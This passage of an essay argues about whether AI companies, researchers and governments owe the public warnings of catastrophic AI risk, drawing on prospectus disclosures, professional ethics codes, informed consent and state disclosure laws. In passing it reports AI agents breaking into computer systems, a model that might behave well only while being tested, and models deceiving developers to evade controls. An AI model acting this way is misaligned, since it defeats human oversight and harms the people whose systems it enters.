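In September 2026 journalists who had seen a leaked draft of Anthropic's prospectus reported that it warned of existential risk. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), 80 of the draft's 261 pages were about risk. The public version also warns that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and 93 of its 335 pages deal with risk, according to CBS News. By comparison, SpaceX's filing had 38 pages of risks out of more than 250, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

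This is weaker evidence of what Anthropic believes than it looks. Companies routinely list every danger they can think of, partly because it is harder to sue them over a danger they disclosed. The warning is also a small part of those 93 pages. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. The phrase CBS quotes doesn't indicate how likely a catastrophe is, unlike Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10%.

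The wording is also written for shareholders. Mint quotes a passage in which Anthropic says its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Anthropic says this could lead to safety incidents, regulation and a worse reputation, which "could adversely affect our business". Most people would worry about things other than Anthropic's business. thezvi points out that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone, so extinction hardly matters to an investment decision.

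DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) objects that the law makes the company warn people who buy its shares, while nobody asked everyone else. A woman who buys one share for $83 is entitled to a description of the risks and may be able to sue if it misleads her. Securities law gives no such protection to her neighbour who buys none, although he is just as likely to die in a catastrophe. The law treats them differently because the company is asking her for money. But she can avoid losing her $83 by not buying the share, while he has no way to avoid the catastrophe.

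Anyone can read the prospectus online, so Anthropic hasn't hidden the warning from the public. But few people look in a 335-page financial document for a warning that they might die. A company that has already written the warning for investors could publish a plain two-page version for everyone else at almost no cost.

### Are the warnings advertising?

Sceptics suspect that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful. The State of AI, a website, argued before the offering that Anthropic had lost little by discussing existential risk and that doing so had helped set it apart from its competitors.

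The offering was a reasonable test of whether fear of extinction sells shares. If it does, a company trying to raise $81 billion should have dwelt on it, but thezvi thinks Anthropic tried to sound as much like a normal company as it could. Trevor Noren, an investment researcher quoted in the Los Angeles Times, said that misbehaving models gave small investors every reason to question the company's growth. But the shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price, so the warnings can't have put many buyers off. Talk of extinction doesn't seem to attract investors much, though it might still attract customers and recruits who want a company that takes safety seriously.

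The charge also fits some warnings better than others. It fits the claim that AI will soon be powerful enough to threaten humanity, which could flatter the company that makes it, better than it fits Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Amodei's message after the listing is a more doubtful case. He promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", as Hindustan Times reports. This sounds good, and the company doesn't have to give anything up until it has to act on it. thezvi takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will pace development only along with the rest of the industry. That could be consistent with Amodei's promise, since Anthropic could hold back one unsafe model without slowing its research in general, but investors and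 the public might understand the promise quite differently.

A self-interested warning can still be true, and people who distrust shareholders' warnings should be at least as suspicious of their reassurances or silence. They should also want to hear from people like the professor, who owns no shares and can't be trying to raise their price. The chief executive can't easily dispel suspicion, but he could publish the test results that make his products look worst.

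## Is machine learning research a profession with duties to the public?

A doctor who discovers that her hospital's ventilators are faulty has to report them, even though she didn't build them and makes no money from them. This is a role duty, a duty attached to a position. A visitor who noticed the same fault ought to mention it too, but if both kept quiet, the patients would have a much stronger complaint against the doctor. If machine learning research is a profession like medicine, researchers might owe the public a warning because of their job, even if they neither contributed to the danger nor made money from it.

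### The marks of a profession

The criteria for a profession vary, but they usually include specialised knowledge, controlled entry, a code of conduct, an aim of serving the public, and a way of disciplining members.

| Mark | Medicine | Engineering in the US | Machine learning research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised knowledge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Controlled entry | Doctors need a licence | Engineers need a licence to approve plans for public works, but not for most jobs in manufacturing | None |
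| Code of conduct | Long and detailed | Yes | General codes for computing, which researchers can ignore |
| Public service aim | The patient's health | Public safety | None that all researchers share |
| Discipline | Medical boards can take away a licence | State boards can take away a licence | Employers can sack people and societies can expel them |

Machine learning researchers have the specialised knowledge but largely lack the other four marks of a profession. Engineering is a closer comparison than medicine, because many American engineers have no licence either.

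Because AI researchers don't need a licence, it is easier for their employers to keep a danger from the public. Doctors who help a hospital hide a dangerous machine could lose their right to practise. Employees who keep quiet about an AI company's failed test don't face that risk, because no board can stop them working in AI afterwards.

### Three codes on reporting danger

Loui and Miller (2007) write in *Ethics and Professional Responsibility in Computing* that computing professionals have obligations to clients, employers, other professionals and the public. Someone who finds a danger that her employer wants to hide can't meet all of these obligations, and a code of ethics ought to help her choose between them.

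The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is an international society for people who work in computing. Its code requires them to report "any signs of system risks" that could hurt people (ACM, 2018). If their leaders don't act, they may have to blow the whistle, but they should look into the matter carefully first, because misguided reports can also do harm. They may reveal confidential information only if it is evidence that somebody has broken the law, an organisation's rules or the code, and then only to the appropriate authorities.

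That last exception could be wide for AI. Under the code, if nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, people should reassess it frequently or not deploy it. A researcher whose company released such a model and stopped testing it would arguably have evidence that the company had violated the code, which she could take to an authority. Computing professionals should also make sure people affected by a data breach hear about it in a "timely and clear manner". OpenAI's 29-day delay in telling the Australian government about the Medicare portal looks poor by that standard.

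ACM wrote its code of ethics for everyone in computing, but it can discipline only its members. Its penalties range from a letter of admonishment to expulsion, and include a ban on publishing in its journals. A publishing ban might hurt a professor but matter little to an engineer, because nobody needs ACM's permission to train a model.

Members of IEEE, a worldwide society for electrical and computer engineers, agree "to disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment". Taken literally, this is the strictest of the three rules, because the duty doesn't depend on managers first failing to act. But the code doesn't specify whom members should tell, so a member could comply by posting her fears on X or, arguably, by emailing her boss.

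A committee at IEEE can discipline members who break the code, and IEEE has sometimes defended members who followed it. In 1972 San Francisco's Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART) fired three engineers who had raised concerns about its automatic train controls. They sued, and in 1975 IEEE's lawyers filed a brief supporting them, according to IEEE Spectrum's *A Passionate Proponent of Professional Ethics for Engineers*. The lawyers argued that engineers have an implied contract to practise ethically, so an employer can't fire them for doing so. The case settled, so no court ruled on the argument.

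That support seems to have faded. Unger, who had led IEEE's investigation of the BART case, later objected when its executive committee shut down an ethics hotline. In IEEE Spectrum's *Nine Ways to Restore Ethics Advice and Support to Strengthen IEEE's Tagline*, a volunteer with more than 40 years' experience complained that IEEE had restricted ethics advice and support for the past 20 years. If a researcher discloses a danger because she promised IEEE she would, and her employer sacks her, she shouldn't count on IEEE's help.

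The code of ethics of the US National Society of Professional Engineers gives the clearest instructions. Engineers who are overruled when life or property is in danger must notify their employer or client "and such other authority as may be appropriate". The code applies only to the society's members, but state licensing boards have similar rules and can revoke an engineer's license.

The Online Ethics Center reprints an opinion from NSPE's ethics board about an engineer who had signed a confidentiality agreement, learned of safety violations and told no outside authority. The board decided that he should have reported them. But in another case, the board excused an engineer who had left a suspicion out of his report at his client's request, because the suspicion was based only on "general surmise and speculation".

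A forecast that AI has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone falls between these cases. It is more than idle speculation if the researcher has reasonable evidence, but it is much less well established than a breach of the building code. NSPE's board has also said that an engineer must advise the client if property damage is both likely and large, which leaves open what to do about a danger that is fairly unlikely but enormous.

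None of the three codes clearly requires professionals to warn the public. The ACM code calls on computing professionals to help the public understand the limitations and vulnerabilities of computers, but they could do that by giving a talk at a library. For a particular danger, the ACM and NSPE codes direct professionals to the authorities, which works only if some authority can act.

Salvador Castro, an engineer at the medical company Air-Shields, discovered a flaw in an incubator that could have killed babies and was cheap to fix. *Engineering Ethics* recounts that the company chose not to fix it, and fired him when he threatened to tell the Food and Drug Administration, which knows about medical devices and can take them off the market. If no agency has similar expertise in AI models and power over them, a researcher has a good argument for telling the public instead, because the point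 of notifying an authority is to protect people. But telling the public goes further than what the members of these societies agreed to.

### What doctors have that AI researchers lack

By 2019 at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, many of them similar to the four principles of medical ethics: respecting people's autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and being just. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) argues that principles work in medicine because it has four things that AI development lacks.

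Doctors share the aim of helping their patients, and they are fiduciaries, which means they must act loyally in the interests of people who depend on their expertise and can't easily check their work. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) gives lawyers and company officers as other examples. AI developers have nobody like a patient whose interests come first. Mittelstadt wrote that companies and their employees owe their main fiduciary duties to shareholders.

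Doctors have also long argued about what a good doctor does, and they have changed their standards after scandals. For example, the Nuremberg Code on medical experiments followed Nazi atrocities. Doctors have proven ways to put principles into practice, such as ethics committees that consider difficult cases. If a doctor is negligent, patients can sue her and a board can take away her licence.

Mittelstadt cites evidence that codes achieve little by themselves. One study found that ACM's code had little effect on the day-to-day decisions of software engineers and students. A meta-analysis found that professional codes reduced unethical behaviour only when organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture. Scientific American's *Computer Programmers Get New Tech Ethics Code* quotes a young programmer who responded to ACM's code by writing, "Now I know what to tell my boss", but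 one person's reaction is much weaker evidence than a meta-analysis. People can have a duty and ignore it, so these studies are better evidence of whether the public can rely on researchers to give a warning than of whether researchers owe one.

A bigger problem for the duty to warn is that AI researchers have no equivalent of a patient. A doctor owes her patient a warning about a drug's side effects because she has agreed to look after him. An AI researcher has agreed to work for a company, and the people who might die in a catastrophe are mostly strangers to both the researcher and the company.

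Since 2019, it has become common for AI companies to publish a safety report when they launch a model, and outsiders can criticise them if they don't. The EU's AI Act and a 2025 California law now require developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to the authorities. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit, though only shareholders can sue them for failing to do so.

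These changes mostly affect companies and directors. Mittelstadt also suggested licensing people who develop high-risk AI, but no major country licenses AI researchers. He thought AI had not yet had a turning point like those that changed medicine. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents in 2026 may turn out to be one, because they frightened people in the field without killing anybody. But AI researchers can't rely on learning from their worst disaster as doctors did, because if it caused human extinction, nobody would be left to revise the code of ethics.

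### Running AI companies like nuclear plants

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years, during which he wrote the safety reports for 12 launches (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*). On 3 October 2026 he published an essay in *The Atlantic* explaining why. He thought OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error" but that more capable AI required a better approach (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*). He called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, but thought the company was launching products too fast to take enough care.

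Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants and busy airports, which have several layers of protection and plan slowly so that one person's mistake doesn't cause a disaster. He wrote that AI companies don't know how to do this, "but other people do". He thought new laws would not be enough, because the problem was the companies' culture. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage.

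The comparison with nuclear power is imperfect because AI safeguards may be harder to check. Engineers know fairly well how a reactor melts down, and they can test a backup pump by switching it on. But a model might recognise a test and behave well only until it ends, a worry that Robinson himself raised, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. AI companies therefore couldn't simply copy the nuclear industry's methods, and Robinson also called for a new science of controlling dangerous AI agents. This difference hardly justifies being less careful than a nuclear plant, especially as he thinks that losing control of AI would do much more harm than a meltdown.

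Robinson's proposal is mainly about organisations. Mittelstadt also wanted people to pay more attention to the ethics of AI businesses, because developers can do only what their employers allow. But a nuclear plant also depends on individuals. In the United States, reactor operators need a federal licence, and any worker can take a safety concern to the regulator. If AI companies worked like that, their staff would have a clear role duty to report danger to managers and regulators. They would also have less need to warn the public, if somebody acted on their reports.

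### Jobs that come with duties

People can have role duties without belonging to a licensed profession. A ship's lookout has to shout if he sees an iceberg, even if anyone on board could have done his job. In *Role Obligations* (1994), the philosopher Michael Hardimon defined a role obligation as a moral requirement that attaches to an institutional role and whose content depends on what the role is for. People who take a job accept all the duties that come with it, including some that nobody spelled out to them, so the lookout has to warn of icebergs even if his contract doesn't mention them.

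Hardimon thought that roles we are born into, such as daughter or citizen, bind us only if they are acceptable on reflection. The same condition seems right for jobs. A lookout for burglars has a clear function too, but he has no moral duty to warn them that the police are coming.

On this account, whether a machine learning researcher has a role duty to warn the public depends on the researcher's work. Someone who makes chatbots answer faster has no more of this duty than a mechanic who tunes a ferry's engines, while someone who tests models for dangerous behaviour is much more like the lookout, or the therapist in *Tarasoff*.

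But a lookout's job is to warn the bridge rather than the passengers. If the captain hears him and sails on towards the iceberg, the purpose of the job gives the lookout a good reason to wake everybody up. His employer might disagree, and could have written a job description that forbids it. Similarly, an AI company could decide that its safety researchers are there to protect it from embarrassment. Employers have a lot of control over what jobs are for, which makes it hard to base a duty to warn on Hardimon's account.

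Dent (2018) argues in *Ethical Considerations for AI Researchers* that people trust technology without understanding its limits, so those who do understand the limits have a personal obligation to be honest and forthcoming about them. He was mostly concerned with faulty predictions in areas such as hiring and criminal justice, but his argument could also apply to catastrophic risk. It is close to Robert Goodin's idea that we have special responsibilities to people who depend on us. However, it would apply equally to an outsider with the same information, so it doesn't show that the job itself creates a duty.

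### Promises to the public

Companies can also create duties by making promises. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A court would probably not enforce this, but OpenAI had volunteered for the kind of duty a doctor has to a patient, which Mittelstadt thought AI developers lacked. A promise to put humanity's interests first isn't quite a promise to warn it, but a company that makes such a promise can't very well hide a serious danger, just as a doctor who puts her patient's interests first can't hide his tumour from him.

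A promise this broad is hard to check. OpenAI made a more specific one when it set up Superalignment, a team that was supposed to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. According to Lawfare, the company publicly pledged 20% of its computing power to the team, then dissolved the team almost as soon as its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in 2024. Leike said the team had been struggling to get computing power. This evidence doesn't establish Lawfare's conclusion that OpenAI was no longer taking catastrophic risk seriously, since a company can close a team and continue some of its work elsewhere. But anyone still counting on the original pledge needed to know that it had lapsed.

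T. M. Scanlon's account of promising explains why. He argued that if we lead people to expect something of us and then don't do it, we have to take reasonable steps to prevent them from losing out, and a timely warning is sometimes enough. A pool owner who puts up a "Lifeguard on duty" sign must take it down when the lifeguard goes home, so that swimmers can decide whether to stay in the water.

Most people had never heard of Superalignment, but they could still have been relying on it. Mittelstadt pointed out that when AI companies commit themselves to ethical principles, they give policymakers a reason not to regulate. If a minister decides a law is unnecessary because a company has promised to be careful, everyone the law would have protected is relying on that promise, whether they know about it or not.

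Broken promises are therefore a ground for a special duty to the public, but a narrow one. It applies to people who made the promise or who speak for the company, and it requires them to tell the public that they have dropped a safeguard. An engineer who joined last month made no promise, so this duty doesn't apply to them.

### The atomic scientists

Nuclear physicists came to expect one another to speak up about danger, although nobody licensed them. In June 1945, seven scientists working on the atomic bomb in Chicago, led by the physicist James Franck, sent a report to the US government. They urged it to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it against Japan, and warned of a nuclear arms race. Eight weeks later the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. The scientists had felt they had a duty to speak because they knew about a grave danger that most people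 were unaware of.

The Franck Report was secret, so its warning went to the authorities rather than the public. Franck's group kept working on the project. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, had already left it in late 1944, after learning that Germany had given up trying to build a bomb. But he agreed to give a personal reason for leaving and didn't warn anyone at the time.

The public warnings came later. Some of the Chicago scientists founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in December 1945, and others formed associations to press for civilian and international control of nuclear energy. Rotblat signed a public manifesto against nuclear war in 1955 and helped start the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed how to prevent such a war. When he received the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, he proposed that scientists take a voluntary version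 of the Hippocratic oath.

Once a field generally accepts a norm like this, newcomers know what their colleagues expect of them, and the public can reasonably expect the same. A physicist who joined a weapons laboratory in 1960 couldn't easily claim that he had never thought about his responsibilities. The Right to Warn letter and "Pacing the Frontier" may be the start of a similar norm among AI researchers. But silence is still normal. By the rough count that thezvi reproduced, fewer than one in ten employees of any major AI company signed the second letter.

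The atomic scientists are weaker evidence that belonging to a field creates a duty. Franck's group appealed to what they knew and to the unusual danger of what they had made, not to any code or role. Those reasons would have been just as good if no physicist had ever agreed with them. The norm probably helped physicists recognise a duty some of them already had.

### Four jobs

The engineer's job gives her little or no duty to warn the public. She keeps training runs going, and the job doesn't require a licence, involve patients or bind her to a promise. If she belongs to ACM or IEEE, she has agreed to report danger. But ACM's president has called its code "a contract among ourselves as professionals" as well as a public statement, so other members may have a stronger claim against her than the public does. She should take her concerns to her managers and then to a regulator, if one has the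 power to act. Joining a society is too small a commitment to require her to risk her career.

The safety researcher has a real role duty, because his job is to look for danger. His first duty is to warn his company. If his managers overrule him about something serious, he should notify an authority, as licensed engineers do. If that fails, he should tell the public that he no longer thinks the safeguards are good enough. People feel safer because the company employs researchers like him, and he shouldn't leave them falsely reassured. His role can also require him to risk being fired, as the BART engineers did, because a safety researcher who gives only the warnings his managers will accept isn't much use.

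Universities give professors secure jobs partly so that they can say things that powerful people don't want to hear. The professor therefore has a modest duty to explain her field honestly to the public and to correct misleading claims about it, including reassuring ones. She can do this with little sacrifice. Every other professor of machine learning has the same duty, whether or not a developer uses their work.

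The chief executive has legal duties to his company and its shareholders, which may sometimes give him reason to stay silent. But he also speaks for the company, so he has to keep its public promises or admit that it has broken them. If the developer has said that it will never release a model it can't control, and he no longer believes it can keep that promise, he must say so. If his duty rested only on promises, a chief executive who never made any would, oddly, have less to answer for than one who promised to be careful and failed. Both should be held responsible, and their part in creating the danger is a much better reason for that than any promise.

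## Do people have a right to be told of risks imposed on them?

A surgeon has to tell her patient about the risks of an operation, and the patient can refuse it even if it would save his life. If AI companies are exposing everyone to a risk of death, it seems that everyone should at least hear about it. This ground for a duty to warn is based on the rights of the people in danger, not on anything particular about researchers. If people have a right to know about a danger, somebody has a duty to tell them, and not telling them wrongs them.

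### Consent in medicine

Informed consent requires that people have enough information and understanding before they accept a risk (LIMSWiki's *Informed consent*). In medicine, the doctor has to disclose the risks, and the patient has to understand them, decide without pressure and be able to say no.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out that the right to refuse treatment lets a single patient with no medical expertise veto what many doctors advise. The right doesn't depend on the patient choosing well. A Jehovah's Witness, for example, can refuse a blood transfusion on religious grounds even if he will die without it.

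Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*, notes that people have proposed informed consent as a way to legitimise risks from technology as well as medicine. The disclosure part of informed consent carries over fairly well to AI, because a company can publish what it knows. It can also disclose that nobody has a reliable figure for the chance of a catastrophe, just as a doctor testing a new drug has to admit that she doesn't know all its risks.

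Making sure people understand a risk is harder. A doctor can ask her patient to explain the operation back to her, but nobody can do this with 8 billion people, some of whom are too young to understand. The most a company can do is write plainly and translate what it writes.

It is also hard to say what would count as accepting the risk voluntarily. Choosing to use ChatGPT doesn't mean agreeing to a risk of extinction, just as buying petrol doesn't mean agreeing to live next to a leaking refinery. People who have never used a computer face the same extinction risk as people who use ChatGPT.

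The power to refuse doesn't carry over at all. A woman who objects to AI can cancel her subscription, but a catastrophe would kill her along with the subscribers. Dakota Digital Academy's *When Safer Than Average Human Drivers* treats informed consent as a matter of degree, and as one of five factors that help to decide whether a risk from technology is acceptable, which leaves room for partial consent. But telling people everything about a risk they can't refuse doesn't obtain their consent, any more than a surgeon obtains a patient's consent by describing an operation he will perform whatever the patient says.

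### The taxi driver who asks

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines that you are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead starts to lift. The driver, annoyed at the delay, asks whether he should try to jump the gap. You would obviously say no, because the jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

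Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compares the driver to Sam Altman, who was then about to release GPT-5. He sees three main differences. Nobody had a reliable estimate of the chance that GPT-5 would cause a catastrophe. Far more was at stake, both good and bad. And the driver asked his passengers, whereas Altman had asked hardly any of the 8 billion people whose lives he might be risking. Häggström thinks all three give Altman even more reason to hold back than the driver.

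He is right that people should be asked, but larger benefits can also justify larger risks. If a relative were dying and the hospital was across the canal, you might well tell the driver to jump it. OpenAI released GPT-5 without killing everyone, but this doesn't show that Altman was entitled to decide for them, just as landing safely wouldn't excuse a driver who jumped without asking the passengers.

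Someone who agrees to one risk hasn't agreed to later ones. Häggström discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who said that a risk of extinction below 2% would not justify halting AI development. If every new model carried a separate 2% risk, humanity would have less than an even chance of surviving 35 releases. Patients consent to each operation separately, and the public would likewise have to agree either to each dangerous model or to a limit on the models' combined risk.

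### Eight billion vetoes

Sven Ove Hansson, the philosopher who argued that risks have to be part of a fair system, thinks informed consent can't work for large projects. His argument is a dilemma about whether everyone a project affects can veto it.

If everyone exposed to a risk could veto it, hardly any large project would go ahead, because somebody always objects to a railway or a power station. If only one person in a million refused to accept a new AI model, there would still be 8,000 refusals, and one would be enough to stop it. *Risk Ethics* raises the same difficulty for theories that base morality on a contract between all members of society. Häggström thinks that if everyone had had a veto, the technological progress that has made people so much richer would have stopped.

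If people can't veto the project, some of them will face the risk without having agreed to it. A majority vote doesn't solve this, because those who lose the vote face the same danger as those who win. Hansson, as quoted by Häggström, thinks it would be inappropriate to call such an arrangement informed consent because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". In medicine, informed consent lets each patient refuse surgery, even if other people want it to go ahead.

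Some refusals are allowed in medicine even though they leave other people worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a drug that would help many people but can't be developed because no one will agree to be a test subject. But a patient who refuses to join a trial removes only himself, and the researchers can ask somebody else. A veto over an AI model would block it for everyone, including people with incurable diseases who would gladly take the risk.

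Contract theorists can avoid the veto by asking what people would agree to, instead of what they have agreed to. But this makes it too easy to leave people out. A chief executive could decide in private that any reasonable person would accept a 5% risk of death in exchange for better medicine, and nobody would have the chance to object.

Another of Hansson's objections to using informed consent outside medicine is that companies can't identify exactly who is affected. That is a problem for a factory whose smoke drifts with the wind, but not for human extinction, which would affect everyone. He also objects that consent only lets people accept or reject a finished proposal, when they should have a say in what the alternatives are. This objection is stronger for AI. By the time a company asks whether it may release a model, it has decided what to build and how fast, and its staff may have been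 using the model for months.

Häggström accepts that informed consent doesn't fit, but he thinks AI companies still need the consent of the population as a whole, given democratically. Even if AI never kills anyone, it could transform everybody's work, and he thinks it unjust to do this to people who haven't agreed. Getting that consent would take elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters knew a lot about it, and in 2025 he thought neither condition was met.

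It is hard to say whose elections these should be. The leading companies are American, but only about 4% of the people at risk live in the United States, and American voters can't consent for everyone else. Häggström wants strict American regulation first and binding international agreements soon afterwards. Governments could then consent for their own people, though not all of those governments would be elected.

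Surveys can't replace a vote. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians in which 48% were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38% were optimistic or excited. These results show that people disagree, but not what risk of death they would accept.

### Telling people without asking them

Suppose the taxi driver doesn't ask, but announces that he is going to jump the bridge. He still treats his passengers badly, but less badly than if he had said nothing. They can fasten their seat belts, shout at him, or get out if he slows down. People can therefore have a right to information about a risk even if they have no right to veto it.

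Suppose the company that runs a dam above a village finds a crack in it, and thinks there is a 1% chance each year that the dam will burst. The villagers have a right to be told, even though they probably shouldn't be able to veto the dam, since it supplies water to a whole region. Once told, they can move away, vote against the politicians who approved the dam, or demand that the company lower the water. The warning is useful even to people who can't do all of these, such as a family that can't afford to move or a visitor who can't vote.

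The right can't cover every risk. Häggström points out that whenever he crosses a street, there is a tiny chance he will set off a chain of events leading to a global catastrophe. It would be absurd to make him announce this to everyone. The villagers also don't need a letter telling them that cars are dangerous, because they already know. The right seems to apply when a danger is serious and those imposing it know something about it that those exposed to it don't.

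*Risk and Rights* (Steigleder, 2012) argues that principles for imposing risks have to take account of the rights of both the people who impose them and the people exposed to them. A right to information meets this requirement better than a right of veto, because a company that has to disclose a risk can still carry on with its work. It might lose customers as a result, or disclosure might lead to a law that stops the work. But the company has little ground for complaint if it could only have continued by keeping people ignorant of the danger.

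This right supports complaints that the duty of people who create a danger doesn't fully explain. If the politicians who approved the dam have read the report about the crack, the villagers can fairly complain that nobody in the government told them, even though the politicians didn't cause the crack.

### Chemicals in the neighbourhood

American law already gives people a right to some information about risks. In 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later, the US Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which requires companies that store large amounts of hazardous chemicals to tell local emergency planners and the fire department what they have. The public can ask to see the records. Many factories also have to report how much of certain toxic chemicals they release each year, and the government publishes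 the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory.

Under the Act, the neighbours can look up the factory by name and sue a company that fails to file its reports, but they can't veto the factory. Companies can withhold the identities of some chemicals as trade secrets if they justify the claim.

Reported releases fell a good deal over the following decade. This is some evidence that companies behave better when people can see what they are doing, but far from conclusive, because the factories estimated their own figures and other environmental rules were also getting stricter.

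The comparison with AI is closest for things that have already happened. A factory can report how much chlorine it released last year, and an AI company can report how many times its models broke into other people's computers. The risk of extinction is much harder to report because nobody knows how to measure it, but a company can still describe its evidence and how worried its own experts are.

### Can the public do anything with it?

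Unlike the villagers near the dam, people cannot move away from a superintelligence, so it might seem pointless or even cruel to tell them that AI could kill them.

However, we don't usually think people lose their right to information when they can't use it to escape. A doctor shouldn't hide a diagnosis from a patient just because her illness is incurable. She might want to stop work or see more of her children. She might also prefer not to know, and someone warning the public can't respect that wish as easily as a doctor can. This is a reason to give the warning calmly, but not to keep it from everyone else.

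The public is also less helpless than the objection implies. People can do so little partly because they can't vote for a policy on a danger they have never heard of. Most people don't have to understand the details. Few families read chemical inventories, but firefighters and journalists do, and they can explain what matters to everybody else. Information about smaller dangers can be useful straight away. The Australian government could have closed the hole in its Medicare portal weeks earlier if OpenAI had told it.

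The objection works better against bad disclosure. A company that publishes hundreds of pages of test results has technically informed everyone, but most people can't use the information. A useful warning would explain what could go wrong, how likely the company's own experts think it is, and what would make the company stop.

Disclosure also doesn't remove a danger by itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) makes this point when it objects to relying on California's new law because "mere transparency is insufficient". AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) is more favourable, and calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules. These views are compatible, because people can have a right to both information and better protection.

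### What the law makes companies disclose

The people who impose a risk should be the ones to tell others about it, so for AI the duty falls first on the developer. Governments share that duty if they let the developer continue, and they can force companies to publish information they would rather withhold.

California tried this with SB 1047 before succeeding with a later bill. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee quoted the Right to Warn letter's complaint about weak disclosure duties and explained that SB 1047 was meant to strengthen them. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024 and asked for the expert report that Bommasani, Singer and colleagues later wrote. They found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the AI industry and argued that more transparency would help consumers, the public and policymakers make better decisions.

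The result was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The law covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its stricter rules apply only to those with annual revenues above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage. The model must do so in certain ways, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control.

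New York's RAISE Act requires the same safety frameworks and reports on new models (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). But companies have only 72 hours to report an incident, and the Act doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Large developers will also have to file an ownership statement with the state's Department of Financial Services (Cybersecurity Law Report, *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*).

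Illinois has also enacted a law covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, so three states now take broadly the same approach.

The European Union's AI Act relies less on the public than on regulators, who can ask for technical documents that developers don't have to publish.

| Law | In force | What developers must publish | What developers must give the authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
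| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | A safety framework, and a report on each new model they release, with summaries of its catastrophic risks | Serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger; summaries of risks from models used internally, normally every three months |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | The same framework and reports as in California | Serious incidents within 72 hours; a statement about ownership |
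| EU, AI Act | August 2025, with fines for these developers from August 2026 | A summary of the data used for training | Serious incidents without undue delay; technical documents on request |

These laws could still change. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill in Congress that would override state AI laws for three years. California, by contrast, published recommendations on 18 November 2026 for further AI safety laws, including security standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

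### What stays private

Californians can read about the models that companies release, but little about the ones they keep internal. Companies send summaries of the risks from internal models to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must keep them confidential. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of SB 53 would have made these risk assessments public, but legislators removed that provision. If the staff who spoke to Mills are right that their companies can't safely release their most powerful internal models, the public has the least information about the models it has most reason to worry about.

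Incident reports are private too. California exempts them from its public records law because releasing them could threaten public safety or hinder the response to an incident. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will produce a yearly report, but it must combine the incidents and omit anything that identifies the companies. A family in California can find out what a nearby factory releases into the air, but they won't be able to learn from the yearly report which company's AI model got out of control.

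Some of this secrecy is reasonable, such as secrecy about unfixed security holes. But that is a reason to delay or omit the details, and hardly a reason to keep withholding the company's name a year later. Companies can also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, but they have to describe and justify what they removed where they safely can.

Many incidents fall outside the reporting rules in California's SB 53. Developers must report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. OpenAI's break-in at the Medicare portal hurt nobody, so California's 15-day reporting deadline probably didn't apply to it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) concludes that California still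 has to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This could matter if, as Coxon charges, executives give the press a softer version of what they say in private. But only the state's attorney general can enforce the rule, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than a millionth of the value of a company worth $1.5 trillion.

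### When an employee has to speak

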